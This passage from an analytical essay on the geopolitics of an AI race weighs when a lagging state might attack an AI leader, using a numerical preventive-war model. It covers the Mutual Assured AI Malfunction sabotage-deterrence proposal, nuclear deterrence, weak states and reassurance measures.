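
| Laggard's situation | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future matters as much as the present (F = 100), and a later war would cost the leader 10 | 100 − cL | 115 | Never |
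| The future matters nine times as much (F = 900), and a later war would cost the leader 10 | 500 − cL | 155 | If its own costs are below 345 |
| The same future, but the laggard's nuclear arsenal still works, so a later war would cost the leader 500 | 500 − cL | 645 | Never |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows which beliefs matter most. A steep fall in the laggard's chances isn't enough to cause war if the leader can make up for it with concessions today. The laggard attacks only if it expects to lose far more over the coming decades than anyone could give it now. Even then, waiting is the better choice if the laggard trusts its nuclear arsenal to survive.

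Fighting a nuclear-armed leader is also dangerous. Suppose the laggard would lose 2,000 in a nuclear war, twice the value of everything in dispute. In the second row, it would still attack if it put the chance of nuclear war below about 17 percent and expected no other losses. A government that thought its survival was at stake might accept such odds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

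### Deterrence by sabotage

In their paper, Center for AI Safety director Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, say they think rivals' fear of an AI leader could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, which should make it hesitate to try. They claim that the major AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

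Their escalation ladder begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or perform badly without revealing who was responsible. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats or attacks against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend ways to keep the stand-off stable, in the hope that it will delay superintelligence. Governments should tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

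Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power only has to retaliate after an attack that is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to strike a country that hasn't attacked anyone, at some point in a gradual process that the two sides may describe quite differently. The leader can use salami tactics, improving its models in steps that each look too small to justify a war.

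*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to contrast a nuclear stand-off with a race to AGI. In the stand-off, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. With π at 0.5 and I at 10, raising D from 1,000 to 2,000 raises that threshold from 1,020 to 2,020. Each side therefore has more reason to hold back as the potential damage from nuclear war grows.

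In the AGI race, the damage a disaster would cause doesn't affect a state's decision whether to hold back. Holding back doesn't make disaster less likely, because a rival may go ahead anyway and nobody can credibly threaten a second strike. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, is in effect an attempt to supply that threat. It can work only if the saboteurs act before the leader finishes, whereas a nuclear submarine can retaliate after its country has been hit.

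The threat of a matching response would not necessarily deter the saboteur either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed the MAIM proposal for the research institute RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Karl Mueller later cited their review for the point that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a better one, as a chess player trades a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which makes escalation more likely.

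Better security could also make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. A leader has every reason to protect its data centres from thieves, but doing so would therefore take away the options for sabotage that are least likely to start a war.

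### Why an attack might never come

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for RAND and concluded that the probability of war is low. They thought preventive war was more likely if a state was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if its rivals were trying to prevent one.

That should worry a leader that considers itself defensive, because a state with the only AGI would resemble the dominant attacker in the original model more than any laggard would. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the main danger from freezing an AI lead is that the leader will attack others to keep it, as we would expect from Monteiro's theory. But this is a judgement about scenarios, and there have been no AI wars to test it against.

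Whether anyone attacks depends heavily on what leaders believe. Discussing the RAND study in *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so it isn't obvious how much to tell policymakers about it. Keeping them ignorant seems a poor safeguard, since they might then learn about a rival's progress in the middle of a crisis.

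War games offer some evidence that beliefs matter. RAND has run exercises in which participants recommend how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is a warning about how officials might reason, but the participants risked nothing by being aggressive, and their advice to the American government is little evidence of how the Chinese government would respond.

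Chinese leaders may doubt that superintelligence is coming, and so see no reason to attack the country leading in AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that China will follow American AI development closely and that American companies can't keep their progress secret. But it also reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. By then it might be too late for other states to stop the leader, which makes war less likely but gives those states little reassurance.

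Even a government that believed in the danger would struggle to decide when to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that the tests are imprecise. An early strike might hit a project that would have failed anyway, while a late one might come after the leader had copied its finished model to a dozen other places. Secrecy makes the decision harder because it hides evidence that would justify an attack, but it also makes it harder for the leader to show that an attack is unjustified.

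Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that crippling America's large and varied AI industry would take far more than a few limited strikes, and that an attack on that scale could bring a nuclear response. Smaller attacks are easier to deny but probably achieve less. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that each site is vulnerable, since no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They say that burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Both arguments can be right, because a state may be able to wreck any particular data centre without being able to stop a country that has many.

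Most attacks would probably delay the leader's advance at best, which makes attacking much less worthwhile. In the second row of the table, the laggard attacks because victory ends that advance for good. If sabotage only postpones it by one period, the laggard keeps its 50 percent chance for that period instead of falling to 5 percent, a gain worth 45. Since nuclear war would mean a loss of 2,000, a chance of escalation above about 2 percent would outweigh that gain, compared with 17 percent when victory was final. The laggard could still find a delay worth the risk if it expected to catch up in the meantime.

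Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran soon replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Iran also couldn't threaten the attackers with nuclear retaliation, so even this modest success is weak evidence of what China or the United States would dare to do to each other.

The lagging state also has less dangerous ways to resist. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learned, and then put the technology to better use. China might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. If China planned to copy American research, it would lose its best source by destroying the laboratories.

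A war could still begin for another reason. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war because of the island's chip factories. Mueller notes that either side in a war over Taiwan might attack AI facilities, even if AI hadn't caused the war.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the laggard?

In the model, the laggard can safely wait if its arsenal will still work after the leader pulls ahead. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems Monteiro relied on, thinks it will. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI won't enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence, because the attacker can't rehearse either under real conditions and the defender has many cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and unpredictable movements. He also doubts that a leader could coerce a nuclear-armed state over its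 vital interests, since the target could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

A disarming strike is difficult because it must destroy every launcher. Suppose the laggard has 200 missile launchers and the attacker can find and destroy each of them with 99 percent reliability. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, the attacker would need about 99.95 percent reliability against each launcher. But the attempts might not be independent. A single breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher at once, and an error in the tracking system could cause many misses.

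Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the danger more seriously because he thinks a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction and leave the defender at the attacker's mercy. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment examined the same possibility in *Foreign Affairs* and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, quotes their view that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, a state could become unrivalled in its ability to coerce others. Patell and Guest cite the *Foreign Affairs* article among the work suggesting that undermining deterrence would require many demanding technical conditions to be met at once.

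Fearon seems to have the stronger argument about what is technically likely, at least while the lead is only months. But a lagging state will act on what it fears, and no one can prove to it that a secret tracking system doesn't exist. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

If China began to doubt its deterrent, it would be easier to build more launchers, hide them better or keep them on higher alert than to attack American data centres. Fearon allows that AGI could drive this sort of arms race and lead to dangerous changes in how states control their weapons. In Monteiro's terms, these measures are internal balancing. They are probably the most likely form of military resistance, because a government can start early, stop at any point and do everything on its own territory.

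Nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest much better than from decline. Even if Fearon is right, China could keep its government and borders while the United States becomes several times richer. Monteiro expected a major power to accept the unipole's lead only if its own economic prospects also looked safe. A secure arsenal therefore gives China less reason to start a war over AI, but no reason to stop competing.

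### States without an arsenal

Most states couldn't deter an AI leader, just as Iraq and Serbia couldn't deter the United States in the 1990s. Most states also have no advanced AI projects for the leader to fear, but it might still demand, for example, that they stop hosting data centres for its rivals or give up a weapon that AI had helped them design. Weak states would face these demands much as they faced demands about nuclear weapons.

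AI could make the older pattern worse in two ways. If it lets the leader fight with fewer casualties, the leader loses less in a preventive war, and in the original model smaller losses from fighting were enough on their own to turn peace into war. AI might also give weak states other ways to deter an attack. Fearon thinks the main way AI could threaten physical security is by helping individuals and small groups acquire chemical and biological weapons. A government with a grievance could use the same help, and Monteiro had already said that some future technology might deter as nuclear weapons do.

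Such a programme would need nothing as visible as a uranium enrichment plant. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, the leader would be more likely to attack on suspicion, and its suspicions would more often be wrong. The weak state would also face a dilemma, because a hidden weapon deters nobody until others learn of it, but revealing an unfinished one invites an attack.

A rival close behind the leader could help weak states somewhat. China could supply them with capable models and better defences against hackers, which is more help than Iraq could get from anyone in 1991. But it couldn't easily protect them from an air campaign, and its friendship with Iran didn't prevent the war of 2026. If the leader pulled so far ahead that China's help stopped mattering, weak states would return to extreme self-help.

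A few states without nuclear weapons could resist by withholding supplies. The Netherlands and Taiwan provide machines and chips that the leader's companies can't easily replace. But both countries rely on American protection, Taiwan for its survival, so they are more likely to bargain for a share of the benefits than to try to bring the leader down.

### What a leader could offer

One way to prevent attacks is to make peace more attractive instead of making war more costly, which Mueller calls "reassure and reward". The leader could share technology, develop some AI jointly with its rivals or let them see more of what it is doing. Judging by the model, a single generous transfer wouldn't achieve much. If the leader gave the laggard in the second row half of today's prize, the laggard would attack whenever its cost of war was below 395. Giving it the whole prize would lower that threshold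 only to 345, because nearly everything the laggard fears losing lies in the future.

Continuing benefits would help more, and Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. The leader could share medicines, forecasts or access to its models, but because it could stop at any time, the laggard may see the arrangement as dependence. Chips, model weights and research methods would be the laggard's to keep, but sharing them would give away part of the lead. A leader determined to freeze the gap will therefore prefer benefits it can withdraw, which reassure the laggard less.

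Patell and Guest explain why promises of restraint are hard to believe. Penalties that would restrain the leader today may not restrain it once it can dominate everyone. The leader's intentions can also change, either because a new president takes office or because power changes the people who hold it. A rival could therefore be wrong to accept the deal even if it is right to trust today's government.

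Expensive gestures can't show that a leader is peaceful, because a government that secretly plans to dominate others gains even more from avoiding a preventive attack than an honest one does, and so would spend just as much to look harmless. Patell and Guest see more promise in spending that the leader recovers only if it keeps its word. For example, it could put assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked. But if breaking the promise would gain it 450, the deposit would have to be worth more than 450, and someone beyond the leader's reach would have to hold it. It is hard to think of a suitable holder once the leader is dominant.

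A leader could instead try to make domination technically impossible by building AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities or refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. A rival would also need to know that the leader had no secret systems and that a restricted system wouldn't help build an unrestricted successor. Even then, a harmless research system might invent a weapon that works without AI.

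Verifying narrower limits is hard for a similar reason. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller and Fearon, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems look alike, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members visibly mark their military AI, perhaps by using separate hardware. This would help a rival judge what the leader's army was using, but it wouldn't limit the general-purpose models that give the leader its advantage.

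Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector might eventually check a site and report only whether its owner was keeping an agreement. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the laggard might reasonably worry that the leader was better at tampering with it.

Shared dangers may be a better starting point for cooperation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a game-theoretic model of the race to include risks that threaten everyone, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Another RAND report models each government's decision to speed up as a trade-off between the gains from being first and the risks. These models clarify what governments would have to believe before they cooperated, but the payoffs are assumptions,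 since nobody has measured them.

The leader may not need complete trust. Patell and Guest point out that even if reassurance only lowered a rival's fear, the rival might wait if it was unsure whether domination is possible or whether the leader wants it. Suppose the laggard in the second row thinks there is an even chance that the leader will crush it, and otherwise expects to keep half of everything in dispute. The nuclear risk it would accept to attack falls from about 17 percent to about 9 percent. A 9 percent risk is still alarming, but the drop suggests that partial reassurance is worth having.

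Some precautions reassure rivals without requiring their trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become resilient enough to get through the transition to AGI however it unfolds, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Spare power supplies and secure networks don't threaten a rival much. But they also make sabotage less effective, so a leader that fully protects its AI industry can't also leave it exposed as a guarantee of good behaviour.

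China's most believable guarantee of survival is its own nuclear arsenal. The United States could strengthen that guarantee by agreeing not to use AI to hunt Chinese submarines or build a national missile shield. The agreement would be fragile, because a tracking program is easy to hide and Washington has left a missile-defence treaty before, but if it failed, China would still have its weapons. A weak state has no nuclear arsenal, so the leader can offer it only a promise like the one Gaddafi accepted.
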